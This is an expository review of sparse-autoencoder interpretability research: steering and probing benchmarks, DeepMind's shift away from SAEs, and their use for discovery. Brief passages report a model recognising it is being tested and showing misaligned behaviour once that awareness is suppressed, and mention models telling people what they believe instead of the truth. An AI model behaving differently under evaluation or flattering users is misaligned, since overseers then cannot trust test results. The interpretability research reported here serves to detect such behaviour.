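At the first layer they examined in detail, copying neurons changed the country correctly 96% of the time but kept the continent intact only 46% of the time. The figures were 95% and 51% for the best SAE, and 94% and 93% for the supervised method. So the model stored the two facts in separable directions, but the best SAE's latents separated them hardly better than neurons did. The other three SAEs did worse than neurons. At a later layer, even the best SAE did slightly worse than neurons.

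The SAEs also lost some of the facts. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activations at the first of these layers with the SAEs' unedited reconstructions, the best SAE preserved 95% of the model's knowledge of countries and the worst only 1%. The experiment covered only 40 cities and used a weak model from 2019. The best SAE also had the newest design.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied to AxBench that SAEs can steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output. The texts that activate a latent may have little to do with what turning it up does. For example, one latent responds strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up to a high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

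Their "output score" measures a latent's effect. They first compare the latent's direction with the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then turn the latent up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check how far the most favoured of those tokens rises in rank and probability. This takes only one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few also closely matched the words that activate them.

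Arad and colleagues took AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B and dropped all latents with an output score below 0.1. The remaining latents averaged a steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so the improvement looks about threefold.

Much of the improvement did not come from the filter. In Arad and colleagues' run, the SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering, so the filter raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different sample of instructions. They also averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1,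 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. These differences make it hard to compare the new SAE scores with AxBench's figures for other methods, but the SAE scores were still below LoRA's at both layers.

The filter removes concepts as well as latents. The other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE's average covers only those whose latents passed. A developer who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts can't use the filtered SAE. Still, the output score is useful because the developer can use it to identify in advance latents that are unlikely to work.

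In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more understandable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They rated each SAE by how well automatically generated labels for its latents predicted which texts activate them. They then steered with 100 latents and scored the results using AxBench's method.

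Ranking the SAEs by interpretability and by steering gave a Kendall's coefficient of 0.298. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. At 0.298, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, so interpretability is at best a weak guide to steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much turning them up changes the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing latents by output score gave smaller gains, to 0.233 and 0.255. The comparison may favour their method, because they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. With latents selected by their method, the link between steering and interpretability fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish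 from zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that the latents whose activity correlates most closely with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

### Better labels, and easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels themselves. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and used this to predict the post's tags. They scored the matches with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag matches for each forum.

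With these labels, SAEs on Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, though still not as well as prompting. On the concept rating alone, they nearly matched prompting. The researchers also tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels and got low scores similar to AxBench's, so a more generous judge or a different steering method is unlikely to explain the improvement.

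But the concepts were very different from AxBench's. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels at each site, regardless of how good the latent behind each label was. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics that an SAE already represented well. Many of these were simple, such as dinosaurs or Formula 1, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. The result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not how often it has a good latent for a concept that somebody else has chosen.

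The choice of latents, and not only their labels, seems to have mattered. Latents selected by the new procedure steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose each latent's strength using 15 responses at a time, whereas AxBench used five. Their method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B, and they did not find out why.

The methods that outperform SAEs have also improved. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering directions on labelled data with a new objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. AxBench's LoRA baseline also turned out to be weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B with a tuned learning rate, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen used the larger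 model, so their scores are not directly comparable with these, but a well-tuned LoRA would probably have beaten their SAEs too.

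## Why did simpler methods win, and what did research teams conclude?

SAEs lost most of these comparisons, and researchers disagree about what the losses mean. The losses are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs unless SAEs had a real chance of beating linear probes.

### Latents add no information

An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so a classifier given the activation could run the encoder first and learn anything that a classifier given the latents can. The reverse is not true, because the SAE loses some information. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued that SAE probes therefore start with a big disadvantage, and that a linear probe with clean data is "in some sense the optimal tool for the job".

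But this argument is about the best possible classifier. Real classifiers can only use certain kinds of rules and learn from a limited number of examples, and latents could help with both problems.

In the earlier example with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, suppose that at most one concept is present at a time, with strength 1, and the task is to detect whether any concept is present. An activation with no concept is at (0, 0), in the middle of the triangle formed by the other three. Whichever direction a linear probe uses, at most two of the three concepts score above the empty activation, so its AUROC is at most 0.67. The sum of the three latents is a perfect detector because it is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. This works because ReLU removes the negative values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones. A small neural network could learn the same rule from raw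 activations, given enough examples.

Latents could also help when labelled examples are scarce. With 20 examples and activations of several thousand numbers, many directions separate the training examples perfectly but do badly on new inputs. If one latent matched the concept, 20 examples might be enough to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help for this kind of reason, but found in their experiment that they didn't.

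### Probes learn the label itself

A probe is trained on the same kind of label that the test uses, but an SAE is trained without it. Even if the SAE has a latent for roughly the right concept, the model's version of that concept may differ from the one used by the people who labelled the data. One commenter imagined a latent for "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. An ordinary probe would learn the benchmark's definition, while a probe on SAE latents would have to rely on the model's. The commenter thought interpretability should be concerned with the model's version, and that a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

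A perfect SAE can lose for a simpler reason. Suppose the label is "A or B", and the negative examples are C and the empty activation. The SAE has one latent for each of the three concepts, each in exactly the right direction. The latent for A is inactive on B, so it misses half of the positive examples. A probe can use any direction, including 60 degrees, halfway between A and B. This direction, (1/2, √3/2), gives B a score of (1/2)(−1/2) + (√3/2)(√3/2) = 0.5, the same as A.

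| Concept present | "A or B"? | Probe at 60 degrees | Latent A | Latent A + latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | no | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1. No single latent exceeds 0.75, counting a tie as half, but two latents together also reach 1. Harmful intent may be a label like "A or B" with many more concepts. If a label covered 20 equally common concepts, one latent would find 5% of the positive examples, and finding all of them would take 20 latents. This would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that a single latent did badly but about 20 were enough to fit the training examples.

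*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when one latent can match a human concept exactly. For an SAE with ReLU, this is possible if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples doesn't touch the one around all the other examples. "A or B" meets this condition, so a latent at 60 degrees could detect it. But SAE training doesn't favor that latent, because it would reconstruct A and B as the same point, while separate latents reconstruct both correctly and still need only one active latent per input.

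### DeepMind's explanations

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts because they assumed harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, that the SAE would have latents for.

They distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training examples: noise, which doesn't help even on similar examples; spurious correlations, which help on similar examples but not on different ones; and the true signal, which helps on both. Noise could not explain their result, because linear probes and probes on enough latents both did almost perfectly on familiar prompts. The SAE probes must have been worse at telling the true signal from spurious correlations. They gave four possible reasons:

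- harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's basic concepts
- the relevant concepts are simple, but the latents represent them poorly
- the SAE has no latents for some of the relevant directions
- the SAE represents spurious patterns just as well as relevant ones

If harmful intent is not a simple combination, even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. Smith and colleagues thought this could be a fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want to detect concepts like harmful intent. Harmful intent could also be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, but that would make the linear probe's strong performance on new prompts surprising. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who went further and suggested that a model's operations may not be based on a neat set of human concepts.

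The evidence for poor or missing latents is more direct. A probe on the SAE's full reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost useful information, regardless of how many latents the concept needs. SAEs also missed simple concepts in SynthSAEBench's artificial activations.

Smith and colleagues also found a spurious pattern in an early version of their data. One of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A sparse probe will use such a latent if it separates the training examples well, because sparsity limits how many latents the probe uses, not what they represent. But spurious latents probably aren't the whole explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues saw only small gains from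 removing irrelevant ones.

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these problems were present at once. Better training could fix poor or missing latents, but it would not simplify a complicated concept.

### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes also have a serious weakness. Even when a model represents every concept as a direction, linear probes may not be able to read each one reliably. Because of superposition, a probe may learn to rely on other concepts that usually appear with the one it is meant to detect.

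This can happen with the three directions. Suppose every input contains two of the three concepts, each with strength 1, and the label is whether A is present. The training data contains A with B, at (1/2, √3/2), and B with C, at (−1, 0). A probe can separate these points using the direction from the second to the first, (3/2, √3/2), which gives scores of 1.5 and −1.5. But when A appears with C, at (1/2, −√3/2), the score is exactly 0, which doesn't indicate whether A is present.

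An SAE trained on the same data could reconstruct it perfectly with one latent for each pair. Neither latent would be active on the new pair, so an SAE probe would have no signal to use. If the SAE had the true directions instead, its latent for A would be 1/2 on both pairs that contain A and 0 on the pair that doesn't. A probe on these latents could therefore outperform the linear probe on new combinations.

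Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many dimensions a model needs for its concepts to be recoverable. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, enough for nonlinear methods but not for linear ones. The estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors.

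On the artificial data, sparse coding given the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe when there were many more concepts. Probes on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations at any size, and more training data didn't close the gap.

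It is unclear how much this matters for real language models. No public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in ordinary text, so the researchers could test only familiar kinds of input. The differences there were small, with average accuracy on Gemma-2-2B of 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. Smith and colleagues' linear probe was also almost perfect on new jailbreaks, so at least one important concept seems easy to detect with a linear probe.

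### The decision at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would, for now, give less priority to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, and would explore other areas. They kept SAEs as one of their tools.

The researchers thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, might never do so, and were probably getting too much of the field's effort. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They still expected SAEs to help with some problems, especially exploring why a model behaves strangely.

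They found their own probing results "disheartening", but would not have changed direction because of those results alone. In an online exchange with Marks, Nanda gave three reasons for the change. Several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks, including probing and unlearning, had failed. Researchers had found many flaws in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents that fail to activate when they should. The few successes seemed narrow and contrived, or were about discovery. Nanda thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them should not be so hard.

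The team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment. Nanda would have been content if the SAEs had performed nearly as well as the linear probe. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

One of the post's authors later compared SAEs to other unsupervised methods, such as clustering. They can give a useful first impression of a model or dataset, but they may leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably work better. The author was unsure whether SAEs were better at suggesting hypotheses than simpler methods that need neither expensive training nor access to a model's activations.

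Smith and colleagues advised researchers who continued with SAEs to spend less time on making them more accurate at a given level of sparsity. They suggested studying the flaws that limit SAEs on practical tasks, or finding ways to get similar results that use fewer resources. They said they might return to SAE research if there was significant progress on the main problems.

### Marks's objections

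Marks disagreed about what the probing experiments had tested. He thought they tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. That idea might have been true, but if it was false, that would count against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. He thought sparse probes might not generalize much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand.

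The "A or B" example supports Marks's point, since even a perfect SAE would have no single latent that matches the probe. But his objection doesn't explain the result with reconstructions. A perfect SAE would rebuild each activation exactly, so a probe trained on the reconstructions would do as well as one trained on the originals. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the probe trained on reconstructions did worse, which is evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

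Marks also thought that when SAEs lose to a simple baseline, the result is often more evidence about interpretability in general than about SAEs. He counted a linear probe used only as a classifier as an ordinary machine-learning method, because it doesn't help anyone understand the model. If such a probe solves the problem, there is less need for interpretability of any kind. But Marks did count it as interpretability when researchers examine a probe to find spurious patterns in a dataset, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. In that case, SAEs lose some credit to another interpretability method. Arthur Conmy, one of Smith's co-authors, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but also thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort spent on them.

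Marks wanted tests in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and others had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They reduced this reliance by removing latents related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still thought the approach could help with harder cases with no simple fix.

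One such case is a model that may tell people what they believe is correct instead of what *it* believes is correct. Both motives produce the same answer when the model and the people agree, so it can be difficult to collect examples that distinguish them. Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of it comes from overseeing a model's thinking when such data is missing. Another participant doubted that this lack of data would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

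Tom McGrath of Goodfire defended SAEs on different grounds, arguing that unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that using SAEs to find unknown unknowns was still promising, but said the team had tested the more ambitious hopes for them.

### From complete explanations to practical tasks

Around the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained its next steps in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up its aim of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and now wanted to work on specific safety problems and measure progress with objective tasks. It advised researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and to use more complex ones only if those failed.

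In the statement, the team treats its 2024 work on SAEs as a warning. The researchers had spent much of that year making SAEs sparser and more accurate without knowing how this would help with anything else, and they learned more when they tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. They concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery", but that researchers who know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Nanda (2025) drew the same distinction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that SAEs were "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses but lost to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when the concept was already known.

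The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognized that it was being tested. Researchers there computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would help with such an abstract concept.

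Later in December, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection of SAEs and transcoders than the first. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. At four layers of each model, the SAEs have up to about a million latents. The new SAEs include changes meant to reduce known flaws, such as latents that are active too often. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of research that used SAEs to study how models work. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that fundamental SAE research was still a low priority for the team, which was providing the SAEs for others to use.

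In 2026 the team published informal updates on other subjects, including how Gemini behaves when it detects that it is being evaluated. Another update is listed among posts by Engels, who had worked on the 113-task study. It reported that extremely simple agents could reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. Finding such differences is a discovery task, so SAEs have simple competitors in discovery too.

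### Other laboratories in 2026

Anthropic continued to use SAEs. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. The company's researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which latents are active. These may point to a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use the latents as probes to search other conversations, so they also use SAEs for detection, but only after SAEs have helped them decide what to detect.

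This work is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of which respond to grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model had answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

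A language model judge chose the new SAE's description of a turn over the ordinary SAE's 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the latents to pick a turn out of ten, it was right 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Averaging makes the general character of a turn easier to see but loses details that distinguish it from other turns.

Goodfire moved further away from SAEs. By February 2026, it had withdrawn support for the demo and programming interface it had built for its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In March, Dan Balsam and McGrath discussed the company's shift from SAEs to geometric structure in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). They meant shapes in activation space that a single direction cannot describe, such as the circle that may represent the days of the week. Goodfire still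 considered SAEs useful for breaking down activations, but it was developing new designs to find such shapes directly.

Several researchers also returned to neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace. They study the neurons inside the MLP, a part of each layer, not the individual numbers in the activations that pass between layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as SAEs do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire found that people can describe the neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

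In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one well-known image model were easy to understand, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data. If language models work the same way, researchers may not need a second network to separate the concepts in them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

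In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs are therefore not the only method that performs worse than training on labelled data when the concept is known.

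## What does it mean to say they are for discovering unknowns?

In the tests of detection and steering, researchers picked a concept first and then measured how well an SAE could find it or produce it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that this is the wrong job for SAEs, and that they are good at finding concepts nobody has specified in advance. Their argument has four premises:

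- In the tasks where SAEs lost, the concept was an input. A researcher named a concept, such as dogs or flattery, and the method had to detect it, steer towards it or remove it.
- In the tasks where SAEs succeeded, the concept was an output. Examples are finding what makes readers engage with a headline, and finding what a language model computes when it writes a rhyme or adds two numbers.
- The methods that win at detection and steering are poorly suited to producing a list of candidate concepts, which is exactly what an SAE provides.
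- Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can check it without the SAE, so an unreliable latent does less harm.

To see why unreliable latents might matter less, suppose a latent for headlines about protests misses half of them. It is a bad detector, but a researcher may still get the idea from it that protests attract readers. The researcher can then have people or a language model mark every headline about a protest, and compare their readership with that of other headlines. The latent's mistakes don't affect that comparison.

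Peng and colleagues softened part of their claim when they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They cut "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the title. In the first abstract, they wrote that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones, and they now write only "separates". They also changed "while" to "even if" in saying that SAEs may be less effective on known concepts. But they slightly strengthened their wording on discovery, from "powerful tools" to "especially powerful tools".

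### Three meanings of "unknown"

As Peng and colleagues use the word, an unknown can be a familiar concept that nobody knew was relevant. For example, everyone understands what a speech about the Postal Service is, but few people could say whether one party gives more of them. Most of the applications they propose involve finding unknowns of this kind, such as which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, or what information from court hearings judges use to decide on bail.

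An unknown can also be a variable that nobody thought to look for inside a model, even though people could describe it once somebody pointed it out.

Finally, a model might use a variable that has no word. The commenter on Smith and colleagues' post who imagined "schmarmful intent" also imagined a general whose foreign soldiers fight with "schmonor", which is close to honour but not the same. The commenter wrote that understanding schmonor would help the general predict what the soldiers will do. Peng and colleagues exclude this kind of unknown because they define a concept by its description in ordinary language.

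### Black and white, mine and theirs

The best-known example of a variable that researchers overlooked comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given each game as a list of squares, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

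Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

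Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model with different labels. Their linear probes classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white were about 75% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same gap, with at most 76% for the colours and up to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

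A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the current player is white. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the model stores m and t as separate directions, a linear probe can only add them up with some weights a and b and a constant c:

| Disc belongs to | Current player | Disc's colour | Linear probe's score |
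|---|---|---|---|
| Current player | Black | Black | a + b + c |
| Opponent | White | Black | −a − b + c |
| Current player | White | White | a − b + c |
| Opponent | Black | White | −a + b + c |

The scores of the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two white cases, so no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones. A small neural network can combine m and t nonlinearly, which is why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked.

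The 75% figure also makes sense. Averaged over a game, about half of the squares are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc would be right on all the empty squares and half of the others, or about 75% overall.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses this variable. They added a probe's direction to the activations to change who owned a disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations. They then found another variable, one they had not expected, that marks the discs flipped by the latest move.

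A linear probe for black and white could not have suggested either variable, because a probe tests only for what its labels specify. Its low score was accurate for those labels, but it made the model's representation of the board look more complicated than it was. This is the strongest support for the idea that probes need to be paired with a method that can suggest what to look for.

But Nanda and colleagues found the right question without an SAE. Later work, such as *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), applied SAEs to Othello-GPT on the grounds that probes show what is accessible but do not separate overlapping features. By then researchers already knew about "mine" and "yours", so an SAE could at most rediscover that distinction.

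### What automatic labels can reach

An SAE can contain a latent for an unknown variable without anyone noticing, because the latent's automatic label may be wrong or too vague.

For familiar concepts, automatic labelling is cheap and works fairly well. The open-source AI research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that language models' explanations were similar to people's, though this is less reassuring when the aim is to find concepts that people would miss.

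Suppose an SAE on Othello-GPT has a latent that is active whenever the current player owns the disc on square C4. The labeller sees lists of moves. The disc on C4 is black in about half of them and white in the rest, so neither colour explains the latent. A plausible label is "C4 is occupied", which is true of every example. But this label would score badly on new games, because the latent stays inactive when the opponent owns the disc. To find the right label, the labeller would have to replay each game and think to check whose turn it is, which is the step that people had missed.

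Variables without a name are even harder to discover. A latent for schmarmful intent would probably get the label "harmful intent" and a good score, since the two almost always occur together. A researcher would think the SAE had found a familiar concept and miss the only new part, which is how schmarmful intent differs from harmful intent. If no word comes close, the label will score badly and the latent will look like one of the many that seem to mean nothing. Researchers could still study such a latent through examples and steering, but they would first need a reason to pick it out.

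Automatic labelling therefore suits the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues mostly have in mind. But the evidence for it does not extend to a model's unfamiliar variables, which matter more for the original hope of catching unanticipated safety problems.

### Exceptions, and a small number of successes

The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not perfectly predict when SAEs outperform simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which are discovery tasks because nobody tells the researcher which flaw to look for. The SAEs seemed promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Conversely, Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes beat several simpler probes at detecting known concepts such as harassment.

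The two groups of results also differ in how researchers chose the tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues reported results for all 113 of their tasks, including those where SAEs did better. Peng and colleagues describe two successes in detail. The one on generating hypotheses about text is a study by the same five researchers, and the one on how language models work used transcoders. They briefly mention a third, in which an SAE helped show that the larger of two language models gave higher probability to old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". These examples show that discovery with SAEs is possible, but not how often people try it and find nothing.

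### Other ways to make a list

A linear probe cannot list concepts, but other alternatives to SAEs can. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes a language network whose activations fell into separate clusters for nouns and verbs. The nouns split further into living and non-living things, although nobody had shown the network these categories. Tigges and colleagues also found neurons that people could describe, which provide a ready-made list of concepts. A fair test of SAEs at discovery has to compare them with methods like these.

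In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared an SAE with other methods on images. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations of DINOv3, an image model. Then, using pictures with hand-labeled objects such as toilets and people, they counted the categories for which at least one latent was a reasonably good detector. The SAE covered 26.4% of the categories. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and a related method each covered 7.9%. K-means clustering covered 2.6%.

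This is good evidence that SAEs produce better lists than older methods. Principal component analysis had a much shorter list, with at most 1,024 directions, but k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had latents, so length cannot explain the whole difference. The clusters did slightly better on one measure, the share of a unit's 16 strongest image patches that show the right category. The experiment tested whether SAEs could rediscover known categories, because the researchers used those categories to pick the best latents. Beattie and colleagues leave finding new scientific phenomena to future work.

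A newer competitor uses a language model as a researcher. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, together with the surrounding text. To describe a new activation, their agent works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads their texts.
2. It guesses a concept that the texts share, such as music.
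3. It averages the activations that fit the guess to get a direction for the concept.
4. It removes that direction from the new activation and searches again with what is left.

The agent needs no training and never sees the text that produced the new activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked it for the five main concepts in summaries of US bills and in short Wikipedia passages. A language model judged how much of each passage's content the five concepts covered, and also compared them with concepts people had written down. The agent beat both Gemma Scope's SAE and a language model trained to answer questions about activations, with coverage 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. The SAE's descriptions were often vague.

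The comparison was not ideal for SAEs. The researchers used a general-purpose SAE, whereas the hypothesis-generation study trained one on each collection of texts. The agent also did poorly on the bills until the researchers added legal documents to its store, though they count it as a strength that this required no retraining. The task was to name what a passage is about, which suits a method that looks up similar passages. The agent would probably have as much trouble as an automatic labeller with a variable such as "mine", since it also has to guess from texts.

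*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding to look for concepts more consistently than SAEs do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words, without needing a list of concepts, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. So the premise that alternatives to SAEs cannot suggest concepts holds for linear probes and steering vectors, but not for the methods that a researcher interested in discovery would consider.

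### What checking can and cannot fix

Peng and colleagues are right that checking can remove false discoveries, if researchers do it on new data. Even if none of 4,000 latents had anything to do with readers' engagement, about 200 would seem to predict it by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Checking the concepts an SAE produces cannot reveal the ones it missed. Suppose ten concepts affect whether people read a headline, and an SAE produces ten candidates, four of them correct. A perfect check removes the six wrong ones, but the discovery recall, the share of relevant concepts that the method found, is still 40%, and nothing in the results shows that six are missing. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies SAEs for images, points out that they are not guaranteed to find the concepts a user wants. It adds those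 concepts by hand, which works only if the user can name them.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Four new and correct hypotheses are progress for a social scientist, but four out of ten is not enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model has *any* dangerous tendency.

Something real can also fail a check. Anyone who tested the "living room" latent on French text, going by its label, would have concluded that it was useless, although it reliably detected the English phrase. For a variable inside a model, there may be no independent check. Nanda and colleagues had perfect labels for their probes because they could work out who owned each disc from the rules of Othello. But nobody can label examples of an unnamed variable, so researchers would have to rely on the latent itself, and its errors would matter again.

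### Comparative and absolute advantage

Peng and colleagues say that SAEs have a "comparative advantage" at discovery. The term comes from economics, where a country has a comparative advantage in whatever it is least bad at compared with other countries, and an *absolute* advantage only in what it does better than they do.

Suppose an SAE detects 60% of harmful prompts and a probe detects 90%, while on a discovery task the SAE finds 10 relevant concepts and a language model agent finds 12. The SAE reaches 67% of the probe's performance at detection and 83% of the agent's at discovery, so its comparative advantage is in discovery, but the agent is still the better choice there. A country that is worse at everything should still specialise where it has a comparative advantage, because it has workers to employ. Researchers don't have to use an SAE at all, so they can choose the best method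 for each task.

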